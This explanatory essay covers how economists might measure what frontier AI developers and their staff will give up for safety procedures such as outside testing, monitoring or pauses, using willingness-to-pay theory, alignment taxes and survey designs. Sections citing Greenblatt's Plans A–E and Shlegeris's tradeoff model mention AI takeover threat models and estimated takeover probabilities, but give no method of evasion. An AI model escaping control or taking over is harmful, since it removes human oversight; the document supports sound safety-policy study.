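# Measuring what AI developers and their staff will pay for safety procedures

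## What it means to put a cost on a safety procedure

A safety procedure is a step that an AI company takes to reduce the risk from a model, such as testing the model before release, letting outsiders review it, monitoring how people use it or pausing its training. Each procedure uses up money, staff time, computing power or part of the company's lead over a rival, which the company could have used for something else. Research on willingness to pay for safety procedures tries to measure how much of these resources companies and their staff will give up. It concentrates on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. This matters in practice because a developer will not carry out a procedure that requires more than it is willing to give up, however well the procedure works.

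Economists have long measured what people will pay for clean air, medical treatment and other things that have no market price. They survey people, run experiments in which participants can lose real money, and infer values from what people have already given up. These methods could in principle be used at AI companies, but nobody appears to have published a survey that makes frontier developers' staff choose between priced safety procedures. Most of the evidence about these staff is therefore indirect, and many of the most reliable numbers come from studies of other people.

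In a hypothetical case, a team at a frontier developer has finished training a model. It can release the model on Monday, or hold it for two weeks while an outside organisation tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The tester charges $300,000. The company's engineers would spend about 400 hours setting up access and answering questions, and the test would use computing power that another project wanted.

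### Cost, believed cost and willingness to pay

"The cost of the test" could mean the resources the test uses: the fee, the hours, the machines and the fortnight. It could also mean what the staff believe the test will use, which may be quite different. People also use the phrase loosely to mean that the test is not worth it, which depends on their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to have the test.

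Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, both vote to release on Monday rather than wait for an outside test. Anna would accept a three-week delay, but she has heard that outside tests always overrun and expects this one to take a month. Ben knows that the test takes two weeks, and he would accept a delay of only one. Both would give the same answer to a survey question about whether outside testing is "too costly". But a reliable schedule from the tester would change only Anna's vote. Ben would change his only if the test were shorter or he were persuaded that the risk is larger than he thinks.

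The resources a test uses can also understate willingness to pay for it. If a third colleague would wait up to five weeks for a test that takes two, she gains the equivalent of three weeks by her own estimate, but the company's accounts don't record that gain.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The US Environmental Protection Agency has to value cleaner air and water when it assesses a regulation, and its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) contain the standard definitions. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would voluntarily pay for an improvement, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to forgo it. Dollars are a convenient unit but have no theoretical significance, so weeks of delay would work as well.

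The definitions differ in their starting point. Write $U(m, 1)$ for how well off a person is with wealth $m$ and the test, and $U(m, 0)$ for the same person without the test. Then willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) are the amounts that make these equations true:

$$U(m - \text{WTP},\ 1) = U(m,\ 0)$$

$$U(m + \text{WTA},\ 0) = U(m,\ 1)$$

Willingness to pay is the most wealth a person who doesn't have the test would give up to get it. Willingness to accept is the least wealth a person who already has the test would take in exchange for losing it. If the team will release on Monday by default, the natural question is how long a delay it would tolerate to get the test. If the company has already promised the test and a manager proposes to drop it, the question becomes what would make up for the loss. Rotteveel and colleagues, who study both measures in health care, likewise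 say that willingness to pay suits decisions in which people stand to gain something and willingness to accept suits those in which they stand to lose it.

Whoever chooses the question therefore assumes something about who is entitled to what. An engineer may see outside testing as an extra that the company could buy. A member of the public may think that untested models should not be on the market, and so would want compensation for going without the test.

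In theory, the two amounts should usually be close. The EPA explains that economists expect a negligible difference as long as the sums are small compared with a person's wealth and substitutes are available. Wealth matters because it limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Substitutes matter because people can spend the compensation on something nearly as good as what they lost. If the company's own safety team could run much the same test, losing the outside test matters little. If only the outside tester has the expertise, or if the point of the test is to have someone independent check the company's work, no sum may make up for losing it.

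The measured difference is often large. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) pooled studies that had measured both amounts for the same good. Rotteveel and colleagues give its overall result as a ratio of 3.28, meaning that on average people wanted more than three times as much to give a thing up as they would have paid to get it. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and goods without a market, and hypothetical questions were not its only cause. It also shrank when people had experience of valuing the good in real markets or repeated trials, and when the method gave them a reason to answer truthfully. None of these conditions fits AI safety testing very well. Much of the benefit of a test goes to the public, and few people have ever had to buy one.

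*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that researchers can estimate a person's willingness to accept by multiplying their willingness to pay by three. In four surveys with real payments, 4,000 US adults gave both valuations for lotteries. The two amounts differed, as they usually do, but were at best weakly correlated, so people who would pay a lot for a lottery did not reliably demand a lot to part with it. The participants were members of the general public valuing gambles, which is very different from engineers valuing a release delay. If the result carries over, though, a survey of what AI staff would pay for a new procedure would be little help in predicting how strongly they would resist the removal of an old one.

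### Units, and who bears them

The two-week test uses up five different things, and the costs land on different people.

| Unit | In the two-week test | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 400 hours of engineers' time | The engineers, if the work comes on top of their normal load; otherwise the projects they leave |
| Money | The tester's $300,000 fee | The company and its shareholders |
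| Computing power | Machines set aside for the tester | The project that had planned to use them |
| Days of delay | A fortnight without the new product | The company, through lost sales and a shorter lead; waiting customers; staff whose bonus depends on the launch |
| Model performance | Any ability the company restricts because of what the test finds | Customers who wanted that ability, and the company if they leave |

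AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any extra cost of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides these costs into lost performance, development effort and time to deployment. He wrote it at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, so his figures are out of date, but his way of measuring is still useful. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to recover it when the model is in use. If a safer model matches the original only when it produces two answers and keeps the better one, the tax is 100%. For development effort, he roughly guessed that making InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions) cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. For time, he reported that the process had taken about nine months with GPT-3, and that by the time he wrote,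 OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three months by reusing data and code. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already made a similar division, into performance, cost and date.

Leike points out that delay costs money even without a rival, because some customers would have paid for the model as it was on each day of waiting. He also notes that a tax expressed as a percentage can't be interpreted without knowing its base. If safety research done by AI systems cost 1% of the budget for a new model before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11% of that budget. But a 10% tax on a product that customers can easily swap for a competitor's might be ruinous.

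Lost performance can rule out a safety procedure altogether. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which covers Google DeepMind's thinking on severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that removing a dangerous ability from a model entirely would be ideal, but that nobody has yet found a technical way to do it and that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. They also concentrate on measures that fit easily into the existing way of building models, because they find it plausible that very powerful systems will arrive by 2030 and want measures that a developer can put in place quickly. Lost performance and difficulty fitting into existing development can therefore affect whether researchers develop a procedure at all, before any release team has to choose.

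Comparing procedures measured in different units requires a common unit. One candidate is "effective serial speed", from *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety research group Redwood Research. It is the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, relative to the rate if it ignored the danger of its own AI systems acting against it. For example, a procedure might delay progress as much as slowing all the company's staff and machines by 20% would. This puts hours, computing power and delay on one scale, but converting that scale into dollars requires further estimates of lost revenue and lost lead over competitors.

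### Whose willingness

An engineer who says that a test is worth two weeks may be describing what she would give up herself, such as her evenings, a bonus that depends on a launch this quarter, or perhaps some of the value of her shares. She may instead be describing what she thinks the company should give up, an opinion she can hold without giving up anything herself. The company makes its own decision, usually through a few executives who answer to investors and may never have heard her view.

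What an employee thinks the company should give up for a safety procedure can differ widely from what she would give up herself. Anna might think that the company should wait six weeks for a test, yet refuse to give up $5,000 of her own pay for it. She can hold both views without hypocrisy, because she gets only a tiny share of the benefit and may reasonably think that the company should pay. A survey question about what "should" happen therefore measures something different from a question about her own salary, and averaging the staff's views will not yield the company's willingness to pay.

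The company's choice depends on its rivals as well as on its own concern about risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of this. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. These produce performance $p$ and safety $s$ as follows:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

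$A$ and $B$ stand for how productive the spending is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for how fast safety and performance grow with computing power. The term $p^{-\theta}$ stands for the difficulty of making a more capable system safe. When $\theta$ is high, every gain in performance undoes some safety, which Jensen and colleagues call a large safety tax. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' combined performance. If a disaster happens, nobody collects the prize and every developer bears a loss.

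Each developer then picks the split that serves it best, given what the others pick. Two companies that fear disaster equally can therefore spend very different amounts on safety if one is far ahead and the other is not. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low, because that developer no longer has to chase performance, but a smaller subsidy can make matters worse. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically and did not fit it to any company's behaviour, so it offers no estimate of what a real developer would pay. It does suggest treating such estimates with care, because an amount measured in one state of the race may not hold in another.

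### Asking people, and watching what they choose

A researcher can infer what the test is worth to the team from the team's answers to hypothetical questions, which gives a stated preference, or from choices the team made that had real consequences, which gives a revealed preference.

Researchers can ask a team about a six-week test that nobody has offered it, and can vary who would see the results to separate concern about safety from concern about publicity. But people don't have to act on their answers, and they may not actually pay what they say they would. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) and other researchers call this difference hypothetical bias.

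Real choices avoid that trouble, but they yield less information than one might hope. Suppose the company holds the release for the two-week test. An observer can conclude that the test was worth at least two weeks' delay to the company. It may have been worth fifteen days or a year. Suppose that the company later has another model ready, that a tester offers a six-week test, and that the only alternative is to release without one. The company releases. The six-week test was then worth less than six weeks' delay. Assume also that the longer test is at least as valuable as the shorter one, and that nothing else about the company's position has changed. With $V_2$ and $V_6$ for the value of the tests and $c_2$ and $c_6$ for the cost of the delays, the two choices together give:

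$$c_2 \le V_2 \le V_6 < c_6$$

So the two-week test is worth between two and six weeks to this company. Even this wide range required two decisions and some strong assumptions.

The upper limit is easy to get wrong, because a company that picks the shorter of two tests might also have been willing to wait for the longer one. Suppose the tester had offered both tests at once and the company had picked the two-week test over the six-week one. It might have accepted up to ten weeks' delay for the short test and twelve for the long one. The short test would then take eight weeks less than the company's limit and the long one only six weeks less, so the company would pick the short test even though it would have waited six weeks for either. Its choice shows only that the extra four weeks of testing were not worth four more weeks of delay to the company.

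Both limits also require that the company had a choice and knew what it was giving up. If a contract obliged it to run the test, the two weeks are not evidence of how much it values the test. If the servers for the launch were not going to be ready until the end of the month anyway, the test did not delay it. If the team expected the test to take three days and the tester overran, the lower limit is three days. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, and a company has some reason to describe an unavoidable delay as a sacrifice for safety.

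Even when a company clearly chooses to wait two weeks for a safety test, the choice reflects the value it places on everything it gets from the test. It may have wanted a certificate to show business customers, or to keep a regulator from objecting. We therefore can't tell how much of the two-week wait was for safety.

A single yes-or-no answer gives little information about what someone would pay. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) examine surveys that ask each person one such question about one price, and warn that the format can produce imprecise and unreliable estimates. A survey can recover some of the lost information by putting different prices to many people. This is harder with frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and no two releases happen under the same conditions.

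### The safety budget

The case so far has involved one procedure, but a developer has dozens to choose from. People who work on AI risk often speak as if a developer had a safety budget, meaning a total amount of usefulness, speed or money that it is prepared to give up for whichever procedures it likes. An older form of this idea appears in the discussion of alignment taxes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, according to an Alignment Forum wiki entry by markovial and Dakara. Companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it.

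Shlegeris's essay for Redwood Research describes what he calls the safety-usefulness tradeoff model. A developer can make a deployment safer by making it less useful, but is only willing or able to do so to a limited extent. Somebody who wants more safety can either invent techniques that provide more safety for each bit of usefulness lost, or get the developer to give up more usefulness. The model assumes that the developer picks procedures by their cost efficiency, meaning the safety gained per unit of cost.

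Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company will accept three weeks' delay in total. The outside test takes two weeks and removes four units of risk. Better monitoring takes one week and removes three. A public pause takes three weeks and removes five. An efficient company would run the test and build the monitoring, which together remove seven units. If somebody finds a way to run the test in one week, the company has a week to spare. If somebody persuades the company to accept six weeks' delay, it can do all three.

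Shlegeris gives two different reasons why a developer might behave like this. In his "rushed reasonable developer" case, the company has the same beliefs and values as the person who worries about safety, but it is in a hurry. It may have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. Such a company decides how much to spend on safety by weighing the danger from its own model against the danger from other people's models. Shlegeris concludes that making this developer more capable tends to increase its safety budget, because further progress is worth less to it and it can be more cautious. He thinks the effect is weaker in practice, since advances leak to competitors.

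Pressuring this developer to raise its budget would be odd, though. If it shares the worried person's beliefs and values, it already spends the right amount, and making it spend more would leave both of them worse off by their own standards. Cheaper techniques and better evidence about the risk would help the developer.

In the "limited political will" case, the company cares much less about the risk than the worried person does, but that person has some influence over the company. The clearest example is staff who can threaten to quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the staff choose which changes to request. They will choose the ones they think add the most safety within that budget, so the tradeoff is still efficient and the budget is still meaningful. The budget measures the staff's bargaining power together with the company's own concern. An employee's willingness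 to make a personal sacrifice, such as leaving a job, can therefore add to what the company pays for safety.

Shlegeris acknowledges that this doesn't always work, because much of the pressure on a developer comes from people whose beliefs differ from the worried person's. They include employees who haven't thought the issue through, outside assessors who must justify themselves to an audience, regulators and the public. A company under such pressure tries to satisfy those people, so when the critics are internal, it will choose the measures with "the best tradeoff between internal appeasement and usefulness cost". In the invented example, it might well choose the highly visible public pause over the test and the monitoring, even though these would have removed more risk in the same three weeks.

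Companies then have no general safety budget to increase. A company that spends three weeks on a visible pause might not spend three weeks on something nobody would notice. Shlegeris suggests judging each proposal by its political feasibility, which depends on the cost to the company but also on how easy the request is to understand, who happens to like it and whether outsiders can verify it. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory restore the efficient tradeoff, because companies would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. He thinks such a law is implausible because he expects companies to run risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed those figures would do something far more drastic than negotiate a cap.

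He expects both kinds of situation to occur, and thinks it plausible that the cases where the model fails are more important. A price measured for one procedure therefore may not apply to another. Single figures for a whole company need the same caution. In *Buck's Shortform*, Shlegeris describes a developer that makes a reasonable effort as one that spends perhaps the equivalent of 10% of its budget on cost-effective ways to prevent catastrophes. He presents this figure as an assumption for a scenario, not as a measurement of any company.

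### Willingness in months of lead

A safety budget can also be expressed as time. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety work before they catch up. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much of this time there is and who provides it. Misalignment risk here means the risk that AI systems with aims of their own take control.

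Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of slow, controlled development with heavy investment in safety. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D the company has little interest in safety, and a small internal team does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the main job is to create the will for one. His estimates of the chance of an AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how strongly he thinks the risk depends on willingness to give up other things for safety.

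The categories are still in use. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises later work by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. For Plan C, it assumes a lead of one to twelve months and a company whose leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover, though even these leaders are biased towards pressing on. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about a proposal from his group, the AI Futures Project, that is also named Plan A and also involves about a decade of slower development.

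A company's lead is the most time it could give up for safety, and it may be willing to give up far less. A company nine months ahead that holds back a model for two weeks has used about a twentieth of its lead. For a company two months ahead, the same two weeks are nearly a quarter. The outside test and the reported delay are the same in both cases, but the company with the shorter lead has given up a much larger share of it. In Plan D the safety team does not control the release date, so its willingness to pay can only show in how it uses the staff and machines it has.

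## How surveys put a price on a safety step

A company's real choices rarely reveal the most it would have given up for a test, so a researcher who wants that figure usually has to ask for it. The simplest method is to ask one direct question. The most elaborate is to give respondents a series of designed choices and fit a statistical model to their answers. The elaborate methods can separate the features of a test that people care about, but they need many respondents, and probably only a few people at a frontier developer have a say in when a model is released.

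### Asking for a number

A researcher could ask, "How many days would you hold this release for an outside test?" Each answer is one person's stated willingness to pay, measured in days. The researcher doesn't need a statistical model to estimate it, so ten executives would provide ten usable numbers.

*PRISM-X* (2026) used an open question of this kind, asking AI users the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers tied the answers to a real purchase, explained why it was in each participant's interest to state a true maximum, and checked that participants had understood. A survey about release dates would normally have no real purchase to tie the answers to.

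When an open question asks people to name their own figure, they may have reasons to answer untruthfully. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) points out that classic open questions are not "incentive compatible", meaning that the truth is not always a respondent's best answer. If the company's leaders will read the results, a safety engineer who would accept a three-week delay might write "twenty" to pull up the average, since she loses nothing by exaggerating, and a product manager might write "zero" to pull it down. People with no such motive may not have a figure in mind.

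### Yes or no at a stated cost

Contingent valuation usually asks for a yes-or-no vote instead of an open-ended answer. The researcher describes a safety test and asks whether the respondent would delay the release by a given time to run it. The researcher assigns the delays at random, so the groups that see different delays should otherwise be alike. The share who vote yes falls as the delay grows, and the researcher can use this fall to work out how willingness to pay, measured here in delay, varies among respondents.

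Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 engineers take part, 100 at each of four delays.

| Delay offered | Share who would hold the release |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 80% |
| 2 weeks | 65% |
| 4 weeks | 40% |
| 8 weeks | 15% |

Half the engineers would accept a delay somewhere between two and four weeks. A straight line between those two points puts the median at 3.2 weeks. The average is harder to find, because nobody knows how long the last 15% would have waited. A cautious researcher can assume that nobody would wait longer than the longest delay that the figures show them accepting. Then 15% would wait eight weeks, 25% four, 25% two, 15% one and 20% not at all:

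$$0.15 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 1 = 2.85 \text{ weeks}$$

The true average is at least this high. It could be far higher, because the survey only asked about waits of up to eight weeks, and some engineers might have waited a year.

Johnston and colleagues also want the question to state how much people would pay, who would pay, how often, by what means and whether payment is compulsory. A question about a release delay should therefore say whether the company alone bears the loss or whether staff bonuses also depend on the launch date. Otherwise some engineers will base their answers on the company's loss and others on their own.

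Courts and governments have relied on contingent valuation for decades, and companies have challenged it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon's consultants gathered evidence that the method could not reliably measure what an unspoiled coast is worth to people who never visit it. The US government responded by convening an expert panel, which published guidelines in 1993. Johnston and colleagues argue that surveys are still the only known way to estimate such values, because people who never visit a place make no purchases that researchers could study. A safety test is similarly hard to value because much of its benefit goes to people who may never use the model.

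### Rankings and points

When surveys ask people to rate how important things are, people tend to rate everything as important. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) avoided this when it surveyed software developers at Microsoft about AI tools for their own work. It listed eight principles of responsible AI, such as privacy, fairness, and reliability and safety, and let each developer select only five for a given kind of task, so adding a sixth meant dropping another.

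Ranking forces people to set priorities, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up for them. A developer who selects "reliability and safety" may be willing to wait a year for it or only an afternoon. A ranking can measure this only if the options include something people would have to give up, such as time.

In swing weighting, respondents weigh safety steps against a drawback such as delay. A respondent imagines a release with every feature at its worst, such as one with no outside test and an eight-week delay. She decides which single improvement she would make first, gives it 100 points, and scores the other improvements against it. Suppose she gives 100 points to removing the whole delay and 60 to adding the test. If every week matters equally, each week is worth 100 / 8 = 12.5 points, so the test is worth 60 / 12.5 = 4.8 weeks of delay.

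Swing weighting produces a figure for each person, so it suits small groups. The study plan for *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatments* proposed using it alongside a choice experiment, and noted that only the choice experiment required a particular sample size. But respondents have to come up with the points themselves, and someone who would never trade eight weeks for a test can still write down "60" without noticing that this score implies they would.

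### Judging described cases

Managers may find it easier to judge a case than to state their priorities. In a vignette study, the researcher writes short descriptions of releases that differ in their features, and the manager judges each one. From these judgments, the researcher infers how much weight the manager gave to each feature.

Suppose a manager reads 40 invented release plans and rates her support for each from 0 to 100. The researcher fits the equation

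$$r_k = a + b_T T_k + b_D D_k + e_k$$

where $r_k$ is her rating of plan $k$, $T_k$ is 1 if the plan includes an outside test and 0 if not, $D_k$ is the delay in weeks, $a$ is her starting level of support and $e_k$ is whatever the equation fails to explain. If $b_T$ comes out at 12 and $b_D$ at −4, she treats a test as making up for three weeks of delay. She never had to name that figure, and may be surprised by it.

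The researcher has to vary each plan's features independently. If every plan with a test also had a long delay, the researcher could not tell which of the two a manager was reacting to. Ratings are also limited as evidence about decisions, because a manager who gives one plan 70 and another 60 might approve both or neither.

Studies of attitudes to AI have used a related method. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked academic AI experts and members of the public to rate 15 scenarios each, drawn at random from 71 possible AI developments. They rated each development's risk, its benefit and whether it would be good or bad overall. In the public survey for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people tended to judge the scenarios they found riskier as worse overall, with a correlation of −0.80.

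That correlation is not a weight like those in the manager's equation, because the participants supplied the risk ratings themselves. Some may have called a scenario risky because they already disliked it. In the manager's case, the researcher decided which plans had a test, so the manager's opinion of a plan could not have influenced whether it had one.

### Designing a choice experiment

Contingent valuation prices a test as a whole, while a discrete choice experiment breaks the test into attributes and prices each one. A survey guide from MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project, uses the example of a beach, which contingent valuation treats as one thing and a choice experiment treats as a "bundle of attributes". In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options whose attributes vary, and the researcher infers from their choices how much each attribute counts.

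*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the method to compare 11 ethical principles. The 829 participants, from the United States, China, Germany and Australia, were potential users of AI, not developers. Each imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and made 11 choices between two AI systems described by four of the principles. Privacy ranked first, followed by justice and fairness. Non-maleficence, the principle closest to safety, ranked fifth. None of the principles cost anything, so the results show which ones people preferred but not how much they would pay for them.

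*Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit* (Forrest, Lagarde and colleagues, 2024) studied how long people would wait for better evidence about a new cancer drug. This is a closer parallel to a release decision, because a team that delays a model to test it also gives up time for evidence. The 870 participants were US adults who had been diagnosed with cancer or had a friend or relative who had. They chose between two drugs that differed in how certain doctors were that the drug would prolong life and how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would take to approve it.

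A researcher who wanted to run such an experiment at an AI company would start by choosing the attributes and the values, or levels, that each can take. An invented set might look like this:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Type of test | By the company's own staff; by an outside organisation; by a government institute |
| Delay to the release | 1, 2, 4 or 8 weeks |
| Engineers' time | 100, 400 or 800 hours |
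| Chance of a serious incident in the first year | 0.5%, 1% or 2% |
| Closest rival's release | Within a month; not for six months |

Five attributes is near the practical limit. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026), which presents free software for building these surveys, caps the number at six because respondents tire quickly beyond that. The levels must vary enough to change people's choices. If the longest delay were three days, nearly everyone might choose the test, and the researcher would learn almost nothing about how much people mind waiting. Forrest and colleagues used waits of zero to two years because drug companies need about 11 to 19 months to collect survival data.

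The invented levels make 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 possible plans, too many for anyone to judge. Software selects a smaller set from which the researcher can still separate the effects. Forrest and colleagues used 40 choices, split into four blocks, and gave each person one block of ten. They removed choices in which one drug was better in every respect or the patient would have died before the drug arrived. An AI survey would have to remove implausible plans, such as a thorough government test that takes a week and 100 hours.

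Each choice should also include the option of releasing now, with no test, no delay and a stated chance of an incident. *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer* used this design, comparing a new treatment whose features varied with standard care that stayed fixed. In Forrest's experiment, people had to choose one drug or the other. If an AI survey offered only two tests, an engineer who wanted neither would still have to select one, and the researcher would count her as a supporter of testing.

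Before the main survey, the researcher tries the questions on a few people and then runs a pilot. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups for most studies, and more for unfamiliar subjects, with participants drawn from the population to be surveyed. Forrest and colleagues tested their wording on 15 people and ran a pilot with 77. A frontier developer might have fewer than 77 people who take part in release decisions, so a pilot of that size could leave no one for the main survey.

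### From choices to weeks

To see how choices become a number of weeks, it helps to begin with only the outside test and the delay. The model assumes that each option $j$ has some value, or utility, to person $i$:

$$U_{ij} = \beta_T T_{ij} + \beta_D D_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$T_{ij}$ is 1 if the option includes an outside test and 0 if not, and $D_{ij}$ is the delay in weeks. The coefficient $\beta_T$ is the weight people give to the test, and $\beta_D$, normally negative, is the weight they give to each week of delay. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, covers everything else that affected the choice, such as a private opinion of the tester or a misread card. People choose the option with the higher utility.

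The researcher can't observe $\varepsilon_{ij}$, and so can only predict how likely each choice is. If these unexplained parts are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing option $j$ takes the logit form:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{V_{ik}}}, \qquad V_{ij} = \beta_T T_{ij} + \beta_D D_{ij}$$

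The sum runs over all the options on the card. Releasing now involves no test and no delay, so its $V$ is zero. In a choice between the test and releasing now, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{test}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_T + \beta_D D)}}$$

A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Willingness to pay is the delay at which the test is no better and no worse than releasing now. There, $\beta_T + \beta_D D = 0$, so

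$$\text{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_T}{\beta_D}$$

Suppose a survey gives a coefficient of 0.60 for an outside test and −0.20 for each week of delay. Willingness to pay for the test is then −0.60 / −0.20 = 3 weeks. With a two-week delay, the test has a utility of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the formula predicts that people choose it 55% of the time. The predicted share falls to 50% at three weeks, where the utility is zero, and to 45% at four weeks, where it is −0.20.

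The coefficients have no natural unit. A group that answered more consistently might produce 1.20 and −0.40. Its members would choose the test 60% of the time at two weeks and 40% at four, but they too would value it at three weeks. Dividing one coefficient by the other removes the effect of consistency, so willingness to pay is safer to compare across groups than the raw coefficients are.

The same equation can include other burdens, such as engineers' time. Suppose every 100 hours of it has a coefficient of −0.05. Leaving delay aside, the test is worth 1,200 hours of work (0.60 / 0.05 = 12 blocks of 100 hours). One week of delay is as bad as 400 hours of work. The outside test in the opening example took two weeks and 400 hours, which gives 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.20 = 0, so this invented group would be evenly split on it.

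The rival's release date needs different treatment. The rival will launch on the same day whether or not the company runs a test, so the date is identical for both options and cancels out of the comparison. It can still change how much a delay hurts. The researcher therefore lets the delay coefficient depend on it:

$$\text{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_T}{\beta_D + \gamma R}$$

$R$ is 1 if the rival will release within a month and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ is the extra weight on each week when $R$ is 1. If $\gamma$ is −0.10, willingness to pay falls from 3 weeks to 0.60 / 0.30 = 2 weeks.

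In the cancer study, people who started with a drug that had no evidence of prolonging life would wait 7.86 months for one with weak evidence, 16.34 months for some evidence and 21.68 months for strong evidence. They would therefore wait only about five months longer for strong evidence than for some evidence. Dividing the published coefficient for strong evidence (2.61) by the one for each year of waiting (−1.04) gives a wait of about 30 months, well above the published 21.68. A likely reason is that Forrest and colleagues also let the weight on waiting depend on how ill the patient was and how long the patient had to live, much as $\gamma$ does for the rival.

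Willingness to pay is the ratio of how much people value a benefit to how much they value money, so two groups can value the benefit equally and still differ in what they would pay. *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment* gave patients and cancer doctors the same choices about kidney cancer drugs. Patients would pay €13,058.80 for an extra month of survival, and doctors would pay €1,656.50. The groups were fairly close when they traded survival against serious side effects. For an extra month, patients would accept a 3.0% higher risk and doctors 4.2%. Most of the gap in price must therefore come from how heavily each group weighed money. Safety researchers and finance staff at an AI company could also agree about the value of a test and still give very different prices for it.

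### How precise the answer is

The three-week figure comes from a sample, and another sample would give another figure. The fitting software reports a standard error for each coefficient, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. For the ratio, a common approximation called the delta method combines them:

$$SE(\text{WTP}) \approx \text{WTP} \sqrt{\left(\frac{s_T}{\beta_T}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_D}{\beta_D}\right)^2 - \frac{2 s_{TD}}{\beta_T \beta_D}}$$

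Here $s_T$ and $s_D$ are the two standard errors and $s_{TD}$ is the covariance, which measures how much the two estimates tend to err together. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose that 400 people answered the invented survey, that the standard errors are 0.06 for the test and 0.02 for the delay, and that the covariance is zero. Each error is then 10% of its coefficient. The standard error of the ratio is 3 × √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.42 weeks, and the interval is 2.2 to 3.8 weeks. With 40 people, the standard errors would be √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The interval would then be 0.4 to 5.6 weeks, so the result would be consistent with either a company that would wait only about three days or one that would wait more than a month.

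Even this understates the problem, because the delay coefficient is in the denominator. If the estimate from a small sample is too close to zero by chance, the ratio becomes very large. Researchers can allow for this by simulating many pairs of coefficients that fit the data and taking the middle 95% of the ratios. For the 40 people, this gives a range of roughly 1.0 to 8.7 weeks.

Published results show the same effect. In the cancer study, the estimate for strong evidence had an interval of 17.61 to 25.74 months across all 870 participants. Among the 180 who had been diagnosed themselves, the estimate was similar, at 22.78 months, but the interval was wider, from 8.77 to 36.79 months.

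Researchers use several rules of thumb to choose a sample size. One requires more than $500c/(at)$ people, where $c$ is the largest number of levels of any attribute, $a$ the number of options per choice and $t$ the number of choices per person. In *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia*, this rule gave 107 patients, though the researchers aimed for at least 300. The invented AI survey, with four delay levels, two options and ten choices each, would need more than 100 people. *Patient Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Cervical Cancer Prevention in Zambia* describes simulations suggesting that precision improves quickly up to about 150 observations and levels off near 300.

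Researchers have also used the method with professional groups. The plan for *Eliciting psychiatric nurses' preferences for workplace violence prevention* is to ask employees about safety measures in their own workplace, as a survey of AI staff would. *What influences emergency general surgeons' treatment preferences for patients requiring nutritional support?* drew on a profession of 4,889 surgeons in the British health service and noted that a little over 100 respondents are typically enough. Release decisions at a frontier developer involve far fewer people than that. If there were 40 and all of them answered, no one would be missing from the sample, but each person's choices would still be noisy. Researchers could reduce that noise only by asking each person more questions, which tires them. Getting busy staff to take part and answer candidly is also difficult.

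### What can distort the estimate

People shown a choice card with many attributes often consider only one or two. If half the respondents ignored the delay, the delay coefficient in the invented survey might shrink from −0.20 to about −0.10. Estimated willingness to pay would then double to six weeks, even though no respondent had become more willing to accept a delay.

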